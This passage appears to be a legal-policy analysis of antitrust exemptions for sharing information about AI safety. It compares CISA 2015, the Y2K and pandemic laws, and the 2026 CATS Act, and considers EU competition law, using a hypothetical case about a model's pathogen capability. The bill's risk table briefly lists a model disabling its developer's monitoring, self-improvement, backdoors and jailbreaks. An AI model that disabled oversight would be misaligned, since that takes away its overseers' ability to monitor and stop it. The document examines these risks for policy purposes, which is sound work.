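The inspector general also blamed the agency for doing too little to recruit participants. The auditors approached 135 participants, but only ten responded. All ten were private and found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress on the quality of the information.

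This is weak evidence about the antitrust exemption, which was in force throughout the period. The table also doesn't count any information companies share under the exemption without using the government's service, either directly or through their industry's information-sharing center.

GAO, Congress's auditor, was more positive overall. Its report *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the act had contributed to sharing between the government and others, partly by leading to automated tools. But a Congressional Research Service brief notes that the department was already developing its service under other legal powers before the act passed. The brief also says that recent inspector general reviews found no sharing of personal information in violation of the act, which had been a main concern in 2015. Those reviews examine how agencies handle information, so they would not necessarily detect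 companies that used an exchange as cover for collusion.

### What happened when it lapsed

The exemption's lapse in 2025 is a better test of its importance. The act expired on September 30, and Congress did not renew it until November 12. Before the lapse, one legislative staffer had estimated that it would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent.

Nothing that drastic seems to have happened. The department kept its automated service running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) had reported it would. According to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of the health industry's sharing center said that companies were less willing to tell the government about threats, and software companies consulted their lawyers more often before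 sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share.

The six-week lapse was a short test, and companies that already shared information had contracts and working relationships and could expect Congress to restore the protections. The lapse suggests that established groups depend on an exemption less than its supporters feared. If the same is true for AI, an exemption would help startups that have never shared anything with a competitor more than it would help the Forum's members, who already have an agreement.

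### The status of the act

Congress has renewed the act only for short periods since it first expired:

- The November 2025 extension ran through January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Congress then left a longer renewal out of that winter's annual defense bill, as MeriTalk reported.
- After a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signed another extension on February 3, 2026, which ran through September. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, describes it as retroactive to the original expiry.
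- A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

If the act expires again, it will still protect exchanges that companies made while it was in force, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted about the first lapse. So if A warned B about a jailbreak on December 10, the exemption would still apply if a customer sued in 2029. If A waited until December 12, the exemption would apply only if Congress renewed the act retroactively.

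The obstacle to a long renewal is a dispute over online speech, which has little to do with antitrust. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, will not support a long renewal unless it also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035, one of which would leave it otherwise unchanged. A House committee unanimously approved its own ten-year version in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

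In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law through 2035 in the next defense bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The House's version of the bill included a renewal, but the Senate had not passed its own version, and the renewal was still unsettled on November 23, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

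### The Year 2000 act

Congress had used a similar exemption once before, for the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to learn which products would fail and how to fix them, often from competitors that used the same equipment. The Justice Department had already approved some of these exchanges in review letters, but companies still worried about being sued under antitrust law or for saying something about a product that turned out to be wrong.

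The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act became law in October 1998, about 14 months before the date change. It exempted conduct from antitrust law if it was "solely for the purpose of" correcting or avoiding date failures, or sharing information to help do so. The exemption explicitly covered making and carrying out agreements, so competitors could plan repairs together as well as discuss them. It did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output, and Congress told courts to read it narrowly. The exemption ended on July 14, 2001.

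Other parts of the act limited the use of a company's statements about its readiness as evidence against it. They also let agencies collect information on the problem while promising not to publish it or use it in a civil suit against the company that provided it. AI developers have a similar concern about capability results, because a company's warning about its own product can later be used against it.

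### The 2006 pandemic law

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 deals with vaccines, drugs and other products for use against epidemics and biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks. Companies might need to agree on who will develop or make which product, and such agreements can restrict competition far more than a warning does. Congress therefore required official approval in two stages.

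In the first stage, the health secretary can call a meeting of companies that develop these products. The secretary chairs it and must notify the antitrust agencies, whose officials may attend. The government keeps a full transcript. Taking part in the meeting is not an antitrust violation, but the exemption does not automatically cover agreements the companies make there.

If they reach a written agreement, the secretary sends it to the attorney general, who has 15 business days to decide, plus up to ten more if necessary. The attorney general consults the FTC's chair and can approve an agreement that would substantially harm competition only if the harm is reasonably necessary to make the product available. Each approval comes up for renewal after three years. If a company uses the information it received for any other purpose, that use is not protected.

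The law resembles section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but it covers a much narrower range of products and gives the attorney general a deadline. It does not seem to have been the obvious choice in 2020, since the six drug companies with the antibody plan asked for a business review letter instead.

### What the exemptions have in common

| | Year 2000 act (1998) | Pandemic law (2006) | CISA 2015 |
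|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date failure in computers, actual or feared | A meeting called by the health secretary, then the attorney general's approval of a written agreement | A cybersecurity threat or vulnerability |
| Conduct covered | Sharing information, and agreements to fix the problem | Developing, making, distributing, buying or storing certain medical products | Sharing indicators and defensive measures, and helping others respond |
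| Safeguards | Sole-purpose test; no boycotts, market division, or fixing of prices or output | Official chair, transcript, review of each agreement | Removal of unrelated personal information; no cartel conduct or exchange of competitive plans |
| End date | July 14, 2001 | Six years at first; Congress later extended it | September 30, 2025 at first; now December 11, 2026 |

Each of these laws protects work on one specific problem, but companies still face antitrust liability if they use that work to restrict competition for some other reason. Congress also gave each law an end date. The 1998 and 2015 laws followed official statements that much of the conduct was already lawful, so they may have changed lawyers' advice more than the law itself. Just Security makes this argument about CISA 2015, crediting it mainly with improving clarity and certainty.

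The laws differ most in whether companies need permission. Under the 1998 and 2015 laws, companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and a court checks only if someone sues. This lets companies act quickly, and the risk to competition is fairly low because these two laws mostly protect warnings and repairs. The 2006 law lets companies agree on production and distribution, so the attorney general reviews each agreement before the companies act on it.

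A law worded like the 1998 act would not exempt the 60-day hold in the pathogen case, because the hold is an agreement on output. CISA 2015 does not cover it either, and A, B and C could hardly plan it without exchanging information about future products. A law modeled on the 2006 one could allow the hold, but if the attorney general took the full 25 business days, about 35 of the 60 days would pass before the companies had an answer. A bill that let companies delay products together and decide for themselves whether they qualified would go beyond all three laws.

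End dates have worked less consistently. The 1998 act could expire in 2001 because the problem it addressed had passed by then. The threat of cyberattacks has no expected end, and CNAS argues that the repeated deadlines for CISA 2015 have produced uncertainty without reform. Dangerous AI capabilities are also unlikely to disappear by a set date. An exemption for sharing information about them could instead be permanent and require Congress to review it regularly, though without a deadline Congress would have less reason to act if companies abused it.

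Congress would also find AI risks harder to define. It could describe the Year 2000 problem in a sentence, and CISA 2015 uses harm to an information system as its test. Neither approach works for a model that helps someone grow a pathogen, because every computer involved may be working normally.

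## The AI antitrust bills of 2026, clause by clause

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which supporters call the CATS Act, defines AI risks by listing six of them and would exempt two kinds of joint work on those risks from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Companies could exchange information and assistance, much as CISA 2015 lets them do for cyberattacks. They could also agree to delay or limit AI models if they notified the Justice Department first. They would not need anyone's approval for either.

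### The six covered risks

Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a covered risk is the potential for AI, at any stage from development to use, to do any of the things in the table. The "covered nations" are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

| Risk | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, distillation, development or use of AI by a covered nation | A significant threat to national security | A Chinese lab copies A's model through fake accounts |
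| Weapons | Substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A's model corrects a beginner's work on a pathogen |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | A significant effect on security, or on national public health or safety, is reasonably likely | An AI agent shuts down a regional water system |
| Loss of oversight | A substantial reduction in the ability of the people responsible to monitor, restrict or stop the AI | A model disables its developer's monitoring |
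| Self-improvement | A substantial risk of one of the dangers above | A model designs a successor that can help build weapons |
| Unauthorized access | A substantial risk of one of the dangers above, or access on behalf of a covered nation | Hackers hide a backdoor in B's model |

Company A's pathogen result, which CISA 2015 does not cover, fits the weapons category. The definition requires only a "potential", with no minimum probability, and the permitted purposes include identifying and testing for a risk as well as preventing it. If B repeats A's test and finds no danger, the companies can therefore share that result too.

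Many jailbreaks would also qualify, because "unauthorized access" includes unauthorized use of a model. A prompt that makes B's model explain how to grow a pathogen would count even though B's computers are working normally, but one that only makes the model insult people would not.

The bill treats "systematic querying" to copy a model's abilities as unauthorized access, even if the attackers paid for each answer. Whether the exemption applies would depend on whom they work for, unless the copying creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. Developers often can't tell who controls a group of accounts, but A and B could compare their records in good faith to find out. If the accounts turned out to belong to a French startup that wanted a cheaper customer-service bot, the exemption would probably not cover any further exchange about them.

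The list leaves out false statements, discrimination, leaks of personal data and most harm to individual users. Developers compete on several of these, so leaving them out reduces the danger to competition. It also makes the bill narrower than the safe harbor the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants, which would cover hallucinations.

### Exchanging information and assistance

The bill would protect exchanges between two or more "non-Federal entities". CISA 2015 defines that term to include companies, nonprofits, individuals and state governments, but not foreign governments. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so A could lend B the researchers who designed its pathogen test. As under CISA 2015, they would not need a contract or have to notify the government. The exemption would apply to federal antitrust law and to state antitrust laws that do not conflict with it.

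A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. These conditions apply only to the recipient. If company A sends a warning and company B's sales staff misuse it, B loses its protection, but A doesn't lose its own under this clause.

The bill doesn't explain what makes controls reasonable. A large developer could use a clean team, as companies do in mergers. At a startup with six employees, the person who fixes the model may also set its price, so a court would have to decide whether a written rule against misuse is enough. The company must also have already "implemented" its controls, so waiting for the first warning before setting them up would be risky.

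The clause on exchanges does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts, or the exchange of price or cost information. This list nearly matches the one in CISA 2015, but the bill's list omits customer lists and information about future competitive planning. These omissions would let A describe a dangerous ability in an unreleased model without coming as close to a forbidden subject as it would under CISA. They would also make it easier to share a list of suspicious accounts, even if one turned out to belong to a genuine customer.

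The bill would still limit what companies could share about their future products. Company A's overall scores and launch date do not help Company B test for a pathogen risk, so A would have trouble proving that it shared them only for security reasons. Compute plans might also reveal costs, which the bill expressly excludes.

The exemption covers only antitrust law. A company would still have to comply with export controls, privacy law and its contracts with customers. Unlike CISA 2015, the CATS Act neither requires companies to remove unrelated personal information nor protects them from other lawsuits over the sharing.

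### Agreements to delay or limit a model

A separate clause lets companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The press release *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes this more narrowly, as delaying or limiting the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The bill has no such category, and it covers agreements to stop training as well as agreements to hold back a finished product.

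Before the delay begins, the companies must send the Justice Department's assistant attorney general for antitrust a written notice that details the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

**The CATS Act would impose no waiting period.** A, B and C could email their notice at 9:00 and start the hold at 9:05, whereas under the 2006 pandemic law the attorney general has to approve an agreement before the exemption covers it. Companies could respond to an urgent danger the same day, but the Justice Department could stop a bad agreement only by going to court. If the department took 45 days to investigate and win an order, only 15 days of a 60-day hold would remain.

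The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and requires no progress reports, but the purpose test may still limit how long a delay can last. If the companies had all fixed the pathogen problem by day 10 of a 60-day delay, they would struggle to show that the remaining 50 days served only to reduce it. An extension would probably need a new notice, because it would change the scope of the restriction.

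The bill also leaves open how specific a notice must be. Suppose A, B and C promise each other to give CAISI 90 days with every new model before release. Just Security argues that the bill would cover coordination on earlier government access. But the companies would have no dangerous test result to describe, because the promise would apply to models they have not built yet. They could name the possibility that a new model will help with biological weapons, since a covered risk need only be a "potential". A court might expect more detail, in which case the companies would do better to file a separate notice for each model.

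**Secret notices.** The Justice Department could use the notice only for the bill's section on injunctions and could not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy makes sense because a notice that describes how a model helps with a pathogen could also help an attacker. But customers might never learn that the companies had agreed to delay three products, and they can't sue over an agreement they don't know about. The department would also have no duty to tell the FTC or state attorneys general.

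The secrecy clause restricts what the government does with the notice but does not expressly stop a private plaintiff from demanding the companies' copy in a lawsuit. The companies would probably have to produce it anyway to prove that they gave notice.

**Boycotts.** The bill's list of forbidden conduct applies to exchanges of information and assistance, but not to agreements on delays. A complete ban on boycotts could have prohibited some useful limits on the use or release of AI. For example, A, B and C might agree to close any account that a Chinese lab uses for distillation, or to release their strongest models only to trusted partners at first. Either agreement could otherwise look like a joint refusal to deal.

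The omission could also protect much less attractive agreements, because the bill doesn't require companies to limit only their own models. Suppose A, B and a cloud provider agree to rent no computing power to a startup, D, until it joins their hold. Because this would limit the "training" of AI, they might claim the exemption for what is otherwise a boycott. But they would have to prove that they acted only to reduce a covered risk, and courts usually read exemptions narrowly. Congress could remove most of the doubt by protecting only agreements in which companies limit their own models or services and don't pressure others to join.

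The clause on delays also doesn't mention price-fixing, but that gap is less worrying. An agreement on prices does not delay or limit a model in the ordinary sense, so a court would be unlikely to exempt it.

A press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct. That overstates the text. The bill only limits what the exemption permits, without prohibiting anything new, and it does not apply that limit to delays.

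### Exclusive purpose and the burden of proof

Both exemptions require companies to act for an "exclusive purpose", meaning no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action can serve other purposes. This is stricter than CISA 2015, which protects companies that act for a cybersecurity purpose even if they also have other purposes.

A court can apply the test fairly easily to a document. If A sends B 20 pages of pathogen results and one paragraph about next year's products, the paragraph is probably insubstantial, though A should still have left it out. A motive is much harder to divide into parts, and companies nearly always gain commercially from protecting their models.

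Suppose, for example, that A, B and C agree to show customers less of their models' reasoning, so that Chinese labs will find the models harder to copy through distillation. The agreement serves a covered purpose, but it also protects the companies' revenue. The companies pass if a court looks only at their immediate aim of preventing distillation, but they may well fail if it asks why they want to prevent it, because protecting their sales is a real reason and not an insubstantial one.

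Congress presumably did not intend an exemption that profitable companies could never use, so a court would probably look mainly at the measure's immediate aim. The companies would still have to show good faith, which they could do with evidence that they chose the measure because it worked against distillation and considered options that would have burdened customers less.

The companies may also have different motives. Suppose A and B agree to the 60-day hold because of the pathogen results, but C's chief executive writes in an email that the hold will give C time to catch up. C would have trouble proving an exclusive purpose, but the consequences for A and B are less clear. Each company has to prove that its own actions qualify, which suggests that A and B could keep their protection. But the clause on delays refers to companies that coordinate for an exclusive purpose, and a plaintiff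 could argue that C's motive disqualifies the whole agreement. Each company would therefore risk losing its protection because of another company's private emails.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it applies, meaning that it more likely applies than not. That standard is not especially high, but the defense depends on what people intended, which a judge can rarely decide from the complaint alone. A company might have to hand over internal messages and let the other side question its executives before it could win. If the evidence all pointed one way, a judge could still end the case before trial.

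An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose customers sue over the hold for $180 million after tripling, and a full defense costs the companies $20 million whether they win or lose. Without an exemption, they have a 50 percent chance of losing, so their expected cost is

$20 million + 0.5 × $180 million = $110 million.

If the exemption cuts their chance of losing to 5 percent, it becomes

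$20 million + 0.05 × $180 million = $29 million.

The exemption removes most of the expected cost, but more than two-thirds of what remains is the cost of the defense. Unlike the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the CATS Act does not let defendants recover legal fees when a claim is frivolous, and it does not reduce triple damages for companies that fail to prove the defense.

For a warning about a jailbreak, the exemption may matter more to the lawyers advising a company than as a defense in court. A plaintiff would already struggle to show that such a warning harmed competition, so the case could end before anyone examined the company's motives. Companies would need the defense most if they agreed to a delay, but their motives would also be hardest to prove in that case.

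### When the attorney general can seek an injunction

The Justice Department can already ask a court to stop antitrust violations. The CATS Act would preserve that power if the companies fail to prove that they acted in good faith and for an exclusive purpose, or if the attorney general shows that their conduct, even if well intended, is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

For example, A, B and C might hold back models that help power companies find flaws in their software. If attackers already had a comparable model, holding these back could leave the power grid in more danger. The attorney general could ask a court to end the hold, but would apparently still have to show that it violated ordinary antitrust law. A violation should be easier to show for an agreement to keep products off the market than for an exchange of test results.

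The bill does not let the attorney general end an agreement merely because it harms customers far more than it improves safety. Suppose a sincere six-month hold reduces the risk of an attack very slightly, while millions of customers wait for a better product. A court could treat that imbalance as evidence of bad faith. But if it still found that the companies had acted in good faith, and the hold did not increase risk, it would have to leave the hold in place.

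### How the text changed between June and July

Latta had offered a similar exemption on June 18 as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The text appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks filed their own version in the Senate on July 13, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. The three texts share much of their language but give officials different powers.

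| | Latta's amendment, June 18 | Schiff and Banks' amendment, July 13 | CATS Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Same | Coordinating or making agreements |
| Who receives notice | Attorney general and FTC | Attorney general | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| What must serve an exclusive purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The action |
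| How officials can remove protection | A finding by either agency of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The same finding by the attorney general | Only through an injunction case, if the companies fail to prove their defense or the attorney general shows that risk will rise |

The June amendment did not expressly protect an agreement to delay. Companies A, B and C could exchange information to coordinate a 60-day hold, but a plaintiff could argue that the hold itself was still illegal. The July bill settles this by expressly covering agreements.

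In a more important change, Latta's amendment would have created no immunity if the attorney general or the FTC "determines" that companies are acting in bad faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". It set no deadline for that finding and did not expressly require a court to confirm it.

Suppose A, B and C gave notice of a hold in 2027, and the attorney general raised no objection. A new attorney general in 2029 might decide that the hold had been unreasonable. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so customers could then argue that the companies had lost their exemption and seek triple damages. A company's lawyer could put little trust in an exemption that depends on what a future official thinks.

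Latta's version let enforcers weigh harm to competition even if a company had good motives. The July bill makes the protection more predictable by requiring the attorney general to persuade a court. But it also replaces the broad test of unreasonable conduct with a much narrower test of whether the companies have made AI risks worse. Congress could have kept a competition test, let a judge apply it, and limited any loss of protection to future conduct.

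The FTC also lost its role in receiving notices and seeking injunctions under the bill. It could still bring a case under its existing powers if it believed the companies did not qualify for the exemption, but it would have to learn about their agreement some other way.

The list of risks changed less. The June and July amendments treated distillation only as a form of unauthorized access. The CATS Act also names it in the category for covered nations, which it lists first. The bill drops harm to "national economic security" from the definition of an infrastructure risk, and it requires a "substantial" rather than a "reasonable" risk before self-improvement counts.

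### The pathogen case under the CATS Act

Here is how the bill would apply to A, B and C.

| Event | Would the exemption apply? | What the companies would need |
|---|---|---|
| A reports to CAISI | No, but A rarely needs it | Nothing under the bill |
| A, B and C compare results for a joint report | Yes | Controls on who sees the results, and no price or cost information |
| CAISI passes A's results to B and C | Probably, if the companies agreed to exchange results that way | Controls at B and C |
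| Researchers exchange results directly | Yes | Controls at each company that receives results |
| The companies discuss a 60-day hold | Probably | A link to the pathogen risk |
| The companies begin the hold | Yes, if they have given notice | Evidence of good faith and an exclusive purpose |
| They continue for another 15 days | Uncertain | A new notice before day 60 |

The companies must give notice before "undertaking" the delay, so they could apparently discuss it first, and they would need to because the notice has to describe the restriction. If the talks failed and they never sent a notice, they would have to rely on the exemption for exchanges of information. Release dates aren't among the subjects that clause forbids, but a plaintiff could argue that the companies discussed them for commercial reasons. Their lawyers might therefore want to file a notice of the proposal before the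 first detailed discussion.

Companies that exchange results and then each decide alone to wait 60 days have no agreement to report. But the bill does not stop a plaintiff from using the protected exchange as evidence of a separate, unreported agreement. If a court inferred such an agreement, the companies would have no protection for it because they had given no notice. They could file a notice as a precaution, but it would look like an admission that they had agreed. Each company's records of its own reasons for waiting would remain as useful as they are now.

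### What the bill adds for a report to the government

The bill adds almost nothing for a company that reports only to CAISI, which rarely needs an antitrust exemption for such a report. The bill's exemption also covers exchanges between at least two non-Federal entities, and CAISI is a federal body.

A report to California's Office of Emergency Services would qualify because a state agency is a non-Federal entity, but a company rarely needs an exemption for that report either. A report to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute would not qualify because the institute is part of a foreign government.

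The exemption becomes useful when a report leads to contact between competitors. Schiff's office says the bill covers coordination through CAISI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Frontier Model Forum. The bill names none of these bodies, but it doesn't require companies to deal with each other directly. If A and B agreed to exchange pathogen results through CAISI, a court would probably treat them as the two non-Federal entities and CAISI as the channel. The companies would then have a defense if a plaintiff accused them of using CAISI as a hub to exchange information unlawfully.

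The bill doesn't address most of the other reasons a developer may hesitate to report. Its secrecy clause covers notices to the Justice Department about delays, but not test results that a company sends to CAISI. The bill also doesn't limit how officials may use those results, so A could still fear that the government will restrict its model.

### Progress in Congress

The sponsors first tried the defense bill because Congress passes one almost every year, which makes it a good way to enact measures that might not pass alone. On June 30 the House voted 224 to 198 to reject the rules for debating its version, and on July 21 it approved a second set 214 to 211, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). It then passed the $1.15 trillion bill mainly along party lines, as reported in Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

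Schiff and Banks' amendment was one of more than 100 that senators filed on July 13. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which here means it remained available for later consideration and was not rejected. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by late November, because the two chambers have to pass the same text and the Senate had not passed its version.

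The separate bills have also made little visible progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the House version, H.R. 9914. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

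The bill has an unusual mix of supporters. Schiff's office listed Google, the only frontier developer to endorse it by name. It also listed the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump. Banks' office also quoted Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, who acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can create competition risks but thought the bill minimized them.

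Their support came before the September slowdown proposal and the companies' request for a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360. That doesn't necessarily mean it opposes the CATS Act, but the bill already covers some coordinated slowdowns. For example, companies could argue that a limit on self-improving AI addresses a listed risk, though they would still have to give notice and prove their purpose.

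The bill would probably not end the *Buist* class action even if Congress passed it. It does not expressly apply to earlier conduct, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began a delay. The four defendants could use it for a future agreement, but would still have to defend their September statements under existing law.

The CATS Act also takes its definitions of antitrust laws and non-Federal entities from CISA 2015, which is due to expire on December 11. If CISA 2015 lapsed before the CATS Act passed, a court could probably still use the old definitions, because Congress would have referred to them deliberately. Congress could avoid the question by copying the definitions into the bill.

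### Two related bills

Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, another sponsor of the CATS Act, proposed a separate AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organizations from the same four countries. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

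The bill would also create a roundtable where government and industry could develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Johnson describes no antitrust exemption in the bill. Companies could use NIST's standards separately with little antitrust risk. The definition might also help them show that an exchange under the CATS Act concerned a real attack. But if they used the roundtable to agree on which accounts to close, they would still need the protection of the CATS Act or another exemption.

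Another House bill, introduced on the same day as the CATS Act, would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. It would also require frontier developers to undergo outside audits and disclose more about their models (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). If the department ordered A, B and C to suspend their models for 60 days, they would not need to agree with each other to do so. But the government would first have to decide that the danger justified an order, whereas under the CATS Act the companies could start a hold as soon as they sent their notice.

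## Competition law outside the United States

If Congress passed the CATS Act, A, B and C would have a defense for their 60-day hold in any American court, but not in Europe, Britain or Australia. Congress cannot suspend another country's competition law, and the big developers sell the same models almost everywhere.

The EU's Court of Justice has applied European competition law to companies covered by an American antitrust exemption. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American exporters join together to sell abroad without breaking US antitrust law. In 1984, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined wood-pulp producers from several countries for coordinating their European prices. Some belonged to an American export association set up under the act. In 1988, the court held that European law applied, wherever the producers had made their agreement, because they had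 carried it out by selling in Europe. It saw no conflict with American law, since the act allowed export cartels but did not require them. The CATS Act would also permit agreements without requiring them. In 1993, the court threw out most of the Commission's findings for lack of evidence, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

British law now covers agreements that companies carry out in the United Kingdom and those likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade there. A, B and C could try to avoid foreign law by holding back their models only in the United States, but a person who wants help with a pathogen could then use the European version. An exchange of test results is even harder to confine to one country, because B's engineers work on a model that B sells worldwide.

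### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that may affect trade between member states and restrict competition. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. The treaty's examples include limiting or controlling production, markets, investment and "technical development", which comes close to describing a coordinated delay.

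Reporting to a government isn't usually a competition law problem in Europe either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and making such a report doesn't involve an agreement with a competitor.

Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning that they are harmful enough by nature that the Commission need not prove their effects. This resembles the American per se rule, with one large difference. European law lets companies try to justify any restriction, including one by object, though they rarely succeed with a cartel. Under Article 101(3), they must prove all of the following:

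- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A, B and C could argue that their hold produces safer models, but they would also have to show that customers benefit enough to make up for the wait. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors would let them count a benefit to society if the people who enjoy it substantially overlap with the customers harmed by the delay. If the hold prevented an epidemic, European subscribers to AI models would benefit along with everyone else.

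Suppose the hold costs 10 million European subscribers €3 a month for two months, or €60 million, and an epidemic would cost the same people €10,000 each, or €100 billion. The hold would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of an epidemic by

€60 million ÷ €100 billion = 0.06 percentage points.

That is a tiny reduction, but the companies would need evidence for it, and no pathogen test is precise enough to provide it. They would also struggle to show that the hold was indispensable, since a common safety test might reduce the risk as much. The last condition is easier to meet because the hold is short, the old models stay on sale, and companies outside the agreement can still release new ones.

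European courts have also sometimes accepted a public-interest reason without using Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to stop lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. This approach is more generous than *Professional Engineers*. But in 2023 the court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object, so it probably would not protect an agreement to keep three products off the market.

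The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. A developer with €40 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to €4 billion, even if it earned little of that in Europe. Customers can sue in national courts for their actual loss, but not for triple damages. Britain's ban closely follows the European one, and its maximum fine is also 10 percent of worldwide turnover (Osborne Clarke, *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK*, 2026).

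### Safety information under the 2023 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) devote a chapter to information exchange. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the main question is whether the information reduces a competitor's uncertainty about how the market will operate, which depends partly on how sensitive and detailed the information is. The Commission takes the strictest view of exchanges about pricing intentions, production capacity, future strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers, any of which can be a restriction by object.

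Safety information ranks in much the same order on this scale as under American law, from fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks at the harmless end to release dates and compute plans at the restrictive end. Results for unreleased models are the hardest to place because they describe a future product. If A tells B only that its model crossed a danger threshold for one pathogen task, A can argue that the result describes a defect it intends to remove, not a feature that customers will choose the model for.

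European law is stricter than American law about one-way messages. If A sends B its launch date and B accepts it without objecting, that can be enough for a concerted practice. *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) concerned a meeting at which five mobile operators discussed what they paid their dealers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and that a company that stays in the market is presumed to use what it learned there. To protect itself, B would have to object clearly or tell the authorities. None of this makes a warning about a jailbreak unlawful, but a message is not safe merely because A asks for nothing in return.

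Sending information through CAISI or an auditor would not take it outside Article 101 either, because the guidelines also cover indirect exchange through third parties, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*. But the Commission accepts that clean teams and independent trustees can reduce the risk in any kind of cooperation, not just in mergers, according to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*. A developer could therefore use much the same safeguards in the EU and the United States.

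The Commission also worries that companies left out of an exchange may find it harder to compete. The French developer Mistral might well complain. In September 2026, it and others accused American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). If A, B and C shared a fix for a jailbreak, and the jailbreak also worked on Mistral's models, sending Mistral the fix would reduce both the legal risk and the danger to the public.

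*The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023) explains that the EU has a safe harbor for some joint research and development agreements. For competitors, it generally applies only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, which would exclude the market leaders. A common pathogen test is more likely to be allowed under the chapter on standards in the EU's guidelines. It would normally raise no concern if any developer could help write it, the process was transparent, everyone could use the test on fair terms, and nobody had to comply with it.

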